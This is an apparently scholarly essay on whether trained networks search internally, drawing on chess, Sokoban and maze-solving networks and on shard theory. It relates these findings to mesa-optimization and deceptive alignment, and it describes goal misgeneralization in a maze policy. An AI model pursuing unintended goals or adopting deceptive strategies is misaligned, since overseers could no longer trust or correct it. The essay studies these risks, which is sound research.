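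The rule for last digits shows how the limits might apply. It takes in two digits, about 6.6 bits, and outputs one, about 3.3 bits, so it easily meets the second limit. The third is harder to apply. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the signal for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the end time of an astronomical measurement, a cost in a table, or the publication year of a journal from its volume number. The rule has one use if these all count as adding 6 and 9, but it may have too many to meet the third limit if each context counts separately.

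Even strict limits would not exclude search. The 30-bit limit would rule out a single component that takes in the state of all 50 doors in a building and returns a route, but it would still allow a search assembled from many local rules, each of which handles a few doors.

"Bag of heuristics" is an empirical claim when the rules are specified well enough for an experiment to count against them. Nikankin and colleagues met this standard, since switching off the neurons for one pattern could have harmed all problems equally, which would have counted against their account. If any simple function counts as a heuristic, the phrase is true of every network, including those that search. This loose sense makes the sceptic's first premise trivially true, but the sceptic then has to give up the second. In the stricter sense, the arithmetic studies support the first premise only for the kind of task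 they tested.

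## A chess network that plays without searching

Adding two numbers doesn't require search, so the arithmetic studies could not show whether learned rules can replace search. Chess is a better test because the strongest chess programs search. Stockfish, the leading engine, uses a form of minimax, working through moves and replies and judging the positions they lead to. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to reproduce Stockfish's judgements without searching.

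### Learning an engine's judgements

Ruoss and colleagues had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the chess site Lichess. The engine spent 50 milliseconds on each move and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. A single copy of the engine would have taken about 24 years to produce all 15.3 billion estimates.

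They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The network receives a position and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. To choose a move, a small program runs the network once for every legal move (about 30 in a typical position) and plays the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

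The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, most of which require several correct moves in a row, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Memorised positions cannot explain the network's score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

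The network did worse against other programs. Its Lichess rating against them was 2299, and in a separate tournament it finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. A player rated $R$ points below an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{R/400}}$$

points per game, which for a gap of 412 is about 0.09. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower rating against programs. People often resign lost positions that programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

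Two weaknesses needed workarounds. The network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It also has trouble finishing won games, because the training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, and so did not favor the shorter one. The network may begin one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually fail to win. When its five best moves all score above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues therefore had the program check them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish also scored them all above 99%, play Stockfish's choice. So the player on Lichess used Stockfish's search to finish games it was already winning.

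The result dates from early 2024, and other networks soon improved on it. Ruoss and colleagues report that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the team behind the engine Leela Chess Zero, play better at a similar size and need less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another searchless network, trained with the newer Stockfish 17 as its teacher to produce moves for any arrangement of the board. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) still cites the 2895 rating as the reference point for chess without search.

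### Where is the optimization?

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished direct from amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer searches for a fresh answer to each problem. *Amortized optimization* means learning to output directly the answers that a search would have found, so that no search runs at the time of use. If $J(s,a)$ is the value of move $a$ in position $s$, a direct optimizer computes

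$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a J(s,a)$$

every time it meets a position. An amortized optimizer is a function $f_\theta$ whose parameters $\theta$ training has adjusted to make $f_\theta(s)$ match $a^*(s)$ on many examples. In accounting, to amortize a cost is to spread it over time. Here the cost is the 24 years of engine time, which Ruoss and colleagues paid once. The labelling version of Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to choose a move, while the largest network takes about 0.06 seconds (on different hardware).

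The program built by Ruoss and colleagues still searches one move deep, because it lists the legal moves, scores each one and picks the best. This search takes place outside the network, which amortizes the evaluation of each move. They also trained a version that outputs a move in a single forward pass by imitating Stockfish's choices. With the same number of training examples, it played about 250 points worse than the version that scores moves.

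Much of the optimization therefore happened before the game began. Stockfish searched for good moves, and gradient descent searched for parameters that predict Stockfish's evaluations. During play, the program is still an optimizing system in the wide sense, because it reaches winning positions from many starting points against an opponent trying to stop it.

The network may also search within a forward pass. "Without explicit search" only means that nobody programmed it to explore future moves. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer may learn to carry out a search step by step across its layers. When they compared networks with the same number of parameters, those with 8 or more layers solved far more puzzles than those with 2 or 4, and the gains stopped at around 16. This is weak evidence of search, since extra layers could also help a network combine heuristics.

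*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares trained networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time for a long search and relies on heuristics developed over years of slower games, which involved a lot of explicit search. The chosen move approximates the result of an optimization that the grandmaster isn't performing at that moment. According to the post, trained networks probably work in a similar way, partly because a forward pass has a fixed number of steps and cannot repeat one procedure for as long as a hard problem requires.

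The comparison is limited because a grandmaster given an hour instead of a second can search, while the network would give the same answer. The two kinds of optimizer also respond differently to a new goal. If the aim became to lose all one's pieces, programmers could change how Stockfish scores positions, and its search would immediately look for ways to lose them. The network would need new labels and more training.

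This difference is relevant to deceptive alignment. Like Block's robot, a network could reproduce a deceptive strategy without doing any search itself. But Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained on an engine's answers is unlikely to do much better than the engine. A network trained purely by imitation would therefore probably need examples of deception, or something close to them, in its data. Training by trial and error doesn't have this limit, because it can discover a strategy that nobody demonstrated.

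### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network in Leela Chess Zero searches internally. Leela normally combines a network with a tree search. The paper studies only the policy network, without the tree search. This network outputs a probability for every legal move in one forward pass, and is about as strong as the network of Ruoss and colleagues. It is also an amortized optimizer, because its developers trained it on the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela.

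In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it chooses the knight's. They call the rook's move the third move, counting each side's moves separately. To make simple pattern recognition less likely, they kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller version of it could not, which left about 22,500.

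Leela's network processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, as in the arithmetic study, replacing a square's activations with those from a slightly altered position that had a different best move. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move ends, the most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

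Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting this one attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the paths that knights, bishops or rooks can take. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

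Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal state as input, to predict the third move. It was right 92% of the time. A similar probe on a network with random parameters was right only 15% of the time, so the first probe's accuracy depended at least partly on what the chess network had learned.

This is evidence of look-ahead, which is not quite the same as search. In a forum post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner explains that the network might look ahead without comparing several lines. It could follow one promising line and, if that turns out badly, fall back on a move that usually seems safe. He strongly suspects that Leela sometimes does compare lines, but the experiments didn't test this.

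Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela compares alternative lines of play, using positions with two lines that it rates about equally. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compares the two. Cruz also found much weaker traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh.

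Even so, Leela's network may not meet the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, which also requires an explicitly represented objective. Jenner thinks the network could search without any representation of the goal of winning, and doubts that anyone could give its search a different goal.

### Look-ahead or long patterns?

A commenter on Jenner's post suggested that Leela recognises patterns that span several moves. For instance, the network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. This rule depends on what can happen on the square of a later move, so interfering with that square would change the answer even if the network never works through the moves.

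A network that uses a general procedure could handle unfamiliar combinations of moves, while one that relies on stored patterns would need many examples of each combination. Cruz's results give some support to both explanations. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also does so from the fifth and perhaps the seventh, and it responds to similar arrangements of squares at each distance, which looks like a reusable procedure. But this head matters more for checkmates, and another head is more active when no checkmate is near, which looks more like stored patterns. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

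The commenter later tried composed chess problems, which are usually designed to be hard to guess. On 1,895 problems with only one winning move, Leela's network chose the correct first move slightly more than half the time. Its separate estimate of its chance of winning averaged about 40% for checkmates whose first move it found and 30% for those it missed, regardless of the checkmate's length. If the network had worked out a forced checkmate, that estimate should have been close to 100%.

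Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that the network often found the first move by luck. The problems differ greatly from the puzzles in the original experiments, so the two results don't conflict. The commenter accepted that the network could mix occasional look-ahead with pattern recognition. Jenner expected most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied what happens when the two conflict. They converted the internal state after each of Leela's layers into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final layer chose a different one. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of these puzzles. It usually begins with a check or a capture, but Leela plays a quiet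 move in 68.3% of cases.

The look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them, the third move's square was again unusually influential, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But the later layers increasingly favoured moves that keep the king safe and limit the opponent's threats. Changing the network's internal state so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved, so the preference for safety is often useful.

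Their findings suggest that the two descriptions are not exclusive. In these puzzles, one network contains both a look-ahead mechanism and heuristics that override it, and neither description alone predicts its moves. Someone who found only the look-ahead would expect Leela to play the checkmate, while someone who saw only the quiet moves might conclude that it never looks ahead. However, the causal experiments covered only one network, and Sandmann and colleagues do not know exactly how it implements the preference for safety.

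### Does gradient descent favour search?

Ivan Vendrov argued in 2022 that gradient descent does not select for inner search. Hubinger and colleagues had expected training to favour search because a search procedure is compact, but Vendrov pointed out that gradient descent adjusts a network with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed amount of computation per forward pass, rather than finding the shortest program. Trying possibilities one after another uses up computation quickly, and stored knowledge may give better answers with the same amount of computation.

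A critic replied that this applies only to brute-force search. The critic defines a search process as anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, even if it doesn't try many candidates. People working on a hard problem, for example, spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

Vendrov agreed that people work this way, but he would not call it very search-like, because they evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities where a typical search algorithm evaluates millions. He also objected that the critic's definition includes methods such as Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations by calculating the answer directly. He concluded that he was using "search" to mean a process that generates and evaluates candidates, while the critic was using it to mean general problem solving.

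Leela's network falls short on both meanings. It can follow a few lines of play at most, so it does little search in Vendrov's sense. It falls short in the critic's sense because it handles only chess and probably cannot accept a new objective. Vendrov's argument seems sound for long searches within one forward pass, but the evidence from Leela suggests that gradient descent can produce short ones where they help. The argument also leaves open whether training favours general problem solving by other means.

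### A game that heuristics cannot play

Chess has enough regularity for a network to replace much of the search with learned patterns. In 2019, a commenter proposed to Shah a game designed to have no such regularity. It uses SHA-256, a *hash function*, which turns any text into 256 bits that look random. Changing one letter of the text produces a result that looks unrelated.

In the one-player version, the game starts from a random string of 256 bits. On each turn the player adds the letter A or B, and the game replaces the string with the hash of the result. After ten turns the player wins if the first bit is 1.

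The ten choices allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences. Each has about an even chance of winning, and the outcomes are effectively independent, so the chance that every sequence loses is about $2^{-1024}$. A computer that tries them all will almost surely find a win, after calculating 2,046 hashes. It could manage with far fewer. If it chooses the first seven letters at random and tries all eight ways to choose the last three, it wins with probability

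$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{8} = \frac{255}{256}$$

and calculates only 21 hashes.

A player who cannot calculate the hash wins about half the time. Experience is no use, because knowing a winning sequence for one starting string doesn't help with the next. A table of winning sequences would need an entry for each of the $2^{256}$ possible starts (about $10^{77}$), so it would be as impossible to build as Block's machine. A network would therefore have to calculate hashes within its forward pass. SHA-256 mixes its input in 64 successive rounds, so even one play of the game involves 640 rounds, probably far too many for a network with 15 or 16 layers.

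Shah then limited his claim to realistic tasks. In most of these, similar situations call for similar actions, and a heuristic can exploit the similarity. Cryptographers design hash functions so that similar inputs do not give similar outputs. The commenter suggested machine learning as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. Shah answered that people learn reasonably well without searching, unless "search" is defined loosely.

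The hashing game is a counterexample to the claim that heuristics can match search on every task, but it doesn't show how much search a useful system needs. In chess, we can measure what search adds by comparing the same network with and without it. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's policy network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 as part of an engine with a modest tree search. With a gap that large, the engine should score about 96% of the points against the network alone, which already plays very strong chess.

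## A Sokoban network whose planning is made of local rules

The experiments on Leela's network did not settle whether it compares alternative lines of play. Researchers have traced much more of the computation in a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They found that simple rules about neighbouring squares carry out a process that resembles search.

### A puzzle that punishes short-sighted moves

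Sokoban is a puzzle played on a grid of floor and walls. The player moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time, and has to get every box onto a target. Stepping into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if that corner is not a target, the puzzle can no longer be solved.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels that exploit this. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its far end, and another target at its entrance with a box right beside it. The player has to begin by pushing the box at the entrance out of the way. The obvious first move, pushing that box onto the target beside it, earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the player can never reach the other box.

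### A network with no built-in planner

Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019. The network learns by trial and error. It gains 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step. The training is "model-free", which means that nobody gives the network a model of the game or a planning procedure. Bush and colleagues trained a copy on 250 million moves, and it then solved 97.3% of new levels of the same kind.

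The network's internal state has the same layout as the board. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. The values of one of these numbers across the whole board form a *channel*. In each layer, small filters calculate a square's new values from the values in the three-by-three block around it, and the same filters apply everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and keeps its state for the next move. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, but otherwise information spreads only one square at a time.

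### Three marks of search

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) asked what well-known search algorithms have in common and found the familiar pattern of candidates, evaluation and repeated refinement.

The candidates do not have to be complete solutions. A search may work on part of a problem, or on the obstacles that any solution would have to get around, so someone who looks inside a network only for finished plans could miss it.

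NicholasKees and janus also gave a reason to doubt that transformers search. Each layer of a transformer has its own parameters, so if a search uses the same routine many times in one forward pass, training has to produce that routine separately in each layer. The Sokoban network reuses its filters at every pass, so it is more likely to search.

### Reading and editing the plans

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never". Although each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, it did far better than a probe that received the square's contents. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers also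 tested whether the network stores its plan as an ordered list of moves and found little sign that it does.

A probe can succeed by picking up something that merely accompanies a plan, as NicholasKees and janus warned. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long way round, and 200 in which a box could. Left alone, the network chose the short way. The researchers then added the probes' pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with the effect of adding random patterns:

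| Route edited | Pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | from the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | from the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network also plays better if it has more time to compute. On 200 levels with a corridor that the player could block, it failed every level when it moved immediately. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first few moves, it solved the vast majority. In a related test, they varied the corridor's length. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no waiting moves for a corridor of two squares, two for a corridor of ten squares, and three for a corridor of fourteen.

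That is what we would expect if a route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor and can change the first move only once it reaches the entrance. The arrows showed this happening. Writing the missing arrow into the network's state by hand also let the network solve levels that it failed unless it waited first, although this worked much better in some layers than in others.

These results are good evidence that the network forms candidate plans and refines them. The evidence that it evaluates them was weaker, because it came mainly from examples in which the arrows first followed an impossible route and then changed to a possible one.

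### Filters that extend a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another copy of the network and explained how the arrows come about. They found that individual channels hold the plan, so it can be read without a probe. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it right. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as *path channels*. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store both an earlier and a later push from the same square, even if they go in different directions.

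When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. Editing the channels also changed the next move more reliably than editing with probes. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe, and edits to the channels for the player's movement succeeded in 53.2%, compared with 20.7%.

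Other filters build the plan. Some respond to the picture of the board and put the first values beside boxes and targets. *Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen the path. If a square has a high value for "right", one filter raises the value for "right" in the square to its right, and another raises it in the square to its left, so paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. A third kind lets a path turn a corner by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's. The turning filters are weaker than the straight ones, so a path usually turns only when it cannot go straight.

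Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters spread back along the path. A simplified version shows how one rule can both build a path and remove it. Let $v_x$ be the value for "push right" at square $x$ in a row of three. In every round, each square adds half the value of the square to its right:

$$v_x \leftarrow v_x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_{x+1},$$

and the rule cuts off any result above 1 or below −1 at that limit. Suppose that the row starts at zero and ends at a target with a fixed value of 2. The square beside the target reaches 1 after one round, the middle square after three and the first after five. If a wall with a fixed value of −2 then replaces the target, the last square falls to −1 after two rounds, the middle one after six and the first after ten.

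Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the real network removes dead ends this way. They looked for moments when the value of a planned push suddenly fell by more than half just after the value at a neighbouring square had turned negative, and they made the neighbour's value positive instead. This prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves, probably because other mechanisms also lower those values. In one large maze, the same kind of edit made the network plan a route through a wall.

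The last mechanism chooses between competing paths. If a square has high values for two directions in the short-term channels, each value lowers the other until only the stronger remains. On a board with two equally good routes, a slight difference was enough to eliminate one within a few steps. When the researchers removed the filters that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also found path channels, plan-extension kernels and this kind of competition in four other copies of the network trained from different random starting parameters.

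### One board, two descriptions

The board below is surrounded by walls. The player starts at A1 and has to push the box from B2 to D4.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | player | floor | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | box | floor | floor |
| **3** | floor | floor | wall | floor |
| **4** | floor | floor | wall | target |

The solution is to push the box right twice, walk round to D1 and push it down twice. Pushing it down twice at the start would leave it permanently stuck at B4, because there are walls below it and to its right.

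A simplified set of the network's rules is enough to find the solution. In the list, "B2 right" is the value for pushing a box to the right from B2. Only right and down matter here, and the influences on each value are added together.

1. The rules for boxes raise B2 right and B2 down equally. The rule for targets raises D3 down, because a box pushed down from D3 lands on the target.
2. The straight filters raise C2 right and B3 down, going forwards from the box, and D2 down, going backwards from the target.
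3. A turning filter passes a value from C2 right to D2 down, where the path from the box meets the path from the target. Another path has reached B4, but walls make both B4 right and B4 down negative.
4. The filters carry these values back one square. C2 right rises and B3 down falls. (A push to the right from D2 would also hit a wall, but the support for D2 down outweighs this.)
5. The values move back another square, so B2 right rises and B2 down falls.
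6. B2 right and B2 down lower each other, and B2 right wins.

Each rule in this list changes a value according to what is on the same square or an adjacent one, and none of the rules refers to a route.

The same six steps are also a search. Steps 1 and 2 begin two candidate routes, one along row 2 and one down column B. Step 3 evaluates them by whether they connect to the target, and one does while the other runs into walls. Steps 4 and 5 strengthen the route that connects and weaken the other, which step 6 rejects. All this happens before the player has touched the box, so the network can discard a route without taking it, unlike a thermostat or a mouse following a smell, which correct their course as they go.

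The second description covers the same events as the first but groups the rules by what they achieve together. The experiments support that grouping. Removing the filters for competition left the network unable to choose between two routes, and changing the negative values at walls stopped it from rejecting a bad route.

We can predict some failures from the local rules that we would miss if we only described the network as searching for a route. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on larger zigzag boards and found that it succeeded up to 15 by 15, then failed because the values faded as the path got longer. When they strengthened the relevant filters by a factor of 1.2, it solved boards of up to 25 by 25. The search description explains why the network benefits from waiting, but we need the filters to explain why it fails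 beyond 15 by 15 and how to repair it.

### Is the network a search-based optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim their network proves the existence of what Hubinger and colleagues called mesa-optimizers. They describe a mesa-optimizer loosely, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition is stricter. It requires search, an objective function and an explicit representation of that objective, and someone could dispute whether the network meets each requirement.

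The filters work only in Sokoban, so one might object to the word "search". They encode how boxes move, and the network's layout suits a game on a grid. Still, the network copes with some unfamiliar boards. Bush and colleagues found that it could plan for five or six boxes instead of four, find a new route when a wall suddenly appeared, and draw up routes on boards with no player. But when a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it sometimes kept to the old one. It also could not plan in a game with different rules without more training.

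If this objection holds, the network doesn't do general-purpose search, the kind NicholasKees and janus consider most worrying. The objection doesn't affect whether the network meets the 2019 definition, which doesn't specify how many kinds of problem a system must be able to search. It matters more for predicting what other networks do. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that networks with other designs may learn different algorithms, though Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of similar planning in a Sokoban network that has no memory and doesn't reuse its filters from layer to layer.

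It is less clear that the network has an objective function. The path values behave somewhat like scores, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network chooses the path with the highest value. But they don't measure the reward from training, which falls with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer was missing a third square. It normally finds short routes because they take fewer rounds to complete, not because it scores them higher for being short.

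So the scores mainly reflect whether a route connects a box to a target and how soon the filters complete it. A search for any working route still has an objective, though a crude one. The network's objective also differs from the one its trainers rewarded. The difference is harmless here, but Hubinger and colleagues worried about such differences.

The hardest requirement to satisfy is that the system represent its objective explicitly. Some channels explicitly mark where the targets are, but the network's tendency to connect boxes with them comes from many filters, including those that start paths at targets and those that make obstacles negative. The preference for short routes exists only in the timing. No single component contains the goal, so an engineer could not replace one component to give the network a different goal. In this respect the network resembles the systems Shah described,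 which do not divide into an objective and the capabilities that serve it. The network searches, but it is a mesa-optimizer only if "explicitly represented" is read loosely enough to count the marked targets and the path values together as the objective.

The strict reading of "mesa-optimizer" gives the sceptic little support. It excludes this network because the network's goal is spread over many parts, even though the network compares routes and rejects the ones that fail. If a spread-out goal is enough to exclude a network, a system could plan ahead without being a mesa-optimizer, and the claim that only a mesa-optimizer could scheme would need a separate defence.

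A sceptic could instead deny that the network is a bag of heuristics, because its rules together form one procedure for finding routes, which a bag of heuristics is supposed to lack. This is partly right, but the procedure does not explain everything the network does. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels. They do not know what determines when the network switches from one box to another, and moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

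But this reply makes the sceptic's first premise much harder to establish. Researchers who examined these filters one at a time would find only simple rules, such as one that copies a value to the next square. To show that a network is a bag of heuristics in the sense that excludes search, they would also have to show that its rules do not combine into a search, which they could not do just by listing the rules.

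## A maze-solving network and the theory of shards: how context-bound drives could add up to one pursuit

The rules in the Sokoban network all serve one task, getting boxes onto targets. A network can also learn tendencies that pull in different directions, which makes it less clear what its goal is, or whether it has one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines such a network, which guides a mouse through mazes.

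### A mouse with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by trial and error. It receives a picture of the maze and moves the mouse one square at a time, starting from the bottom left. During training it earned 10 points whenever the mouse reached the cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues then tested the network with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Sometimes the mouse went to the cheese, but in other mazes it ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that in new conditions a system competently pursues a goal its trainers did not intend.

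Going to the top right would not have been enough in training, because the cheese could be on any free square in the block. The mouse had to reach the block and then find the cheese, so both tendencies were useful. Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with blocks of other sizes. The two networks trained with the smallest blocks, one and two squares wide, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. That fits this explanation, since a mouse that reaches such a small block has almost no searching left to do.

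Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model could predict the mouse's choice 82.4% of the time from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. Its choice therefore depends on the situation.

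The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is the most surprising of the three because it ignores walls. A mouse that only wanted to eat soon would respond to the number of steps to the cheese instead. Mini and colleagues conclude that nearby cheese activates the pursuit of cheese, but the evidence for this is modest. Without that distance, the model's accuracy is still 81.7%, and in 13 networks trained with blocks of different sizes, the distance had the expected effect in only nine. The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is much clearer. Accuracy falls to 75.9% without that distance, and its effect had the same direction in all 13 networks.

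### Editing the network to move the mouse

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each holding a 16-by-16 grid of values. Eleven of these channels have high values at the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in all eleven with values from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

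Raising just one of the 32,768 values could also redirect the mouse. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, the probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen place averaged about 0.65 after an edit to one channel and 0.70 after an edit to all eleven. Moving real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

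Another edit made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. The researchers recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activations as the mouse moved. A similar edit strengthened the pull of the corner, and applying both edits at once produced both effects. This suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate inside the network.

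One could object that these edits change what the network registers about the maze, not what it pursues. On this view, the eleven channels record where the cheese is, and some later part of the network turns that record into movement. Consistent with this, subtracting the difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The researchers answer that any motivation must consist of simpler operations, none of which looks like a motivation on its own. That is reasonable, but changing a recorded location can only send the mouse somewhere else, and could not make it flee from cheese.

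Mini and colleagues did not work out how the network finds its way along a path, so it is unknown whether it searches as the Sokoban network does. More is known about what it pursues. Anyone who predicts that it will always head for the cheese will be wrong in more than a quarter of the mazes with a fork, and Mini and colleagues suggest that trained policies in general may pursue several goals that depend on context.

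### Shard theory

Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze project, had already developed a theory of this kind with Quintin Pope. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", called *shards*, which form through reinforcement. Suppose someone tells a joke, sees a friend smile, and finds this rewarding. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to meet the friend. If this happens often enough, it produces a shard that influences decisions only when friends are involved.

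Turner gave another example in a comment on *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022). A parent might claim to love their child unconditionally. If a machine turned the child's brain into Napoleon's, the parent might discover that the love depended on recognising certain features of the child. Turner would say that the parent now described their values more accurately, not that the values had changed.

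*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* describes shards as context-activated heuristics and says that shard theory predicts this structure in some machine-learning systems. Shard theory is therefore a version of the bag-of-heuristics description in which the heuristics carry values. The post also criticizes the theory for having no way to quantify its concepts, which makes any shard-based explanation hard to disprove.

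One can find shards, like heuristics in the loose sense, in almost any policy by dividing it into fragments that operate in different contexts. The theory is substantive only if the fragments favour different outcomes, as the cheese and corner tendencies do. It must then explain how the fragments combine.

### When several drives act as one

Suppose that each drive $i$ gives every available action $a$ a score $u_i(a)$, and that each drive has a weight $w_i$. The total score of an action is

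$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(a).$$

The *softmax* rule, which also turned scores into probabilities in the arithmetic example, then gives the policy

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b e^{V(b)}.$$

At a fork in the maze, for example, the cheese drive might give the cheese path 2 points, and the corner drive might give the corner path 1 point. If both drives have a weight of 1, the mouse takes the cheese path 73% of the time. If the cheese drive's weight falls to 0.25 when the cheese is far away, the mouse takes the cheese path only 38% of the time.

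For given weights, this policy is the solution to an optimization problem. Take any policy $p$ and add its expected total score to its entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$, which is larger the more random the policy is. Since $V(a) = \ln \pi(a) + \ln Z$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[V] + H(p) = \ln Z - \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The last sum measures how much $p$ differs from $\pi$. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. So the softmax policy is the only policy that maximizes expected score plus entropy.

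If the weights never change, $V$ works as a single utility function, no matter how many drives contribute to it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness uses the same formula, so an observer who guessed $V$ could predict the system's choices as well as anyone could. As with that measure, the system doesn't need to search, because it can calculate each probability directly.

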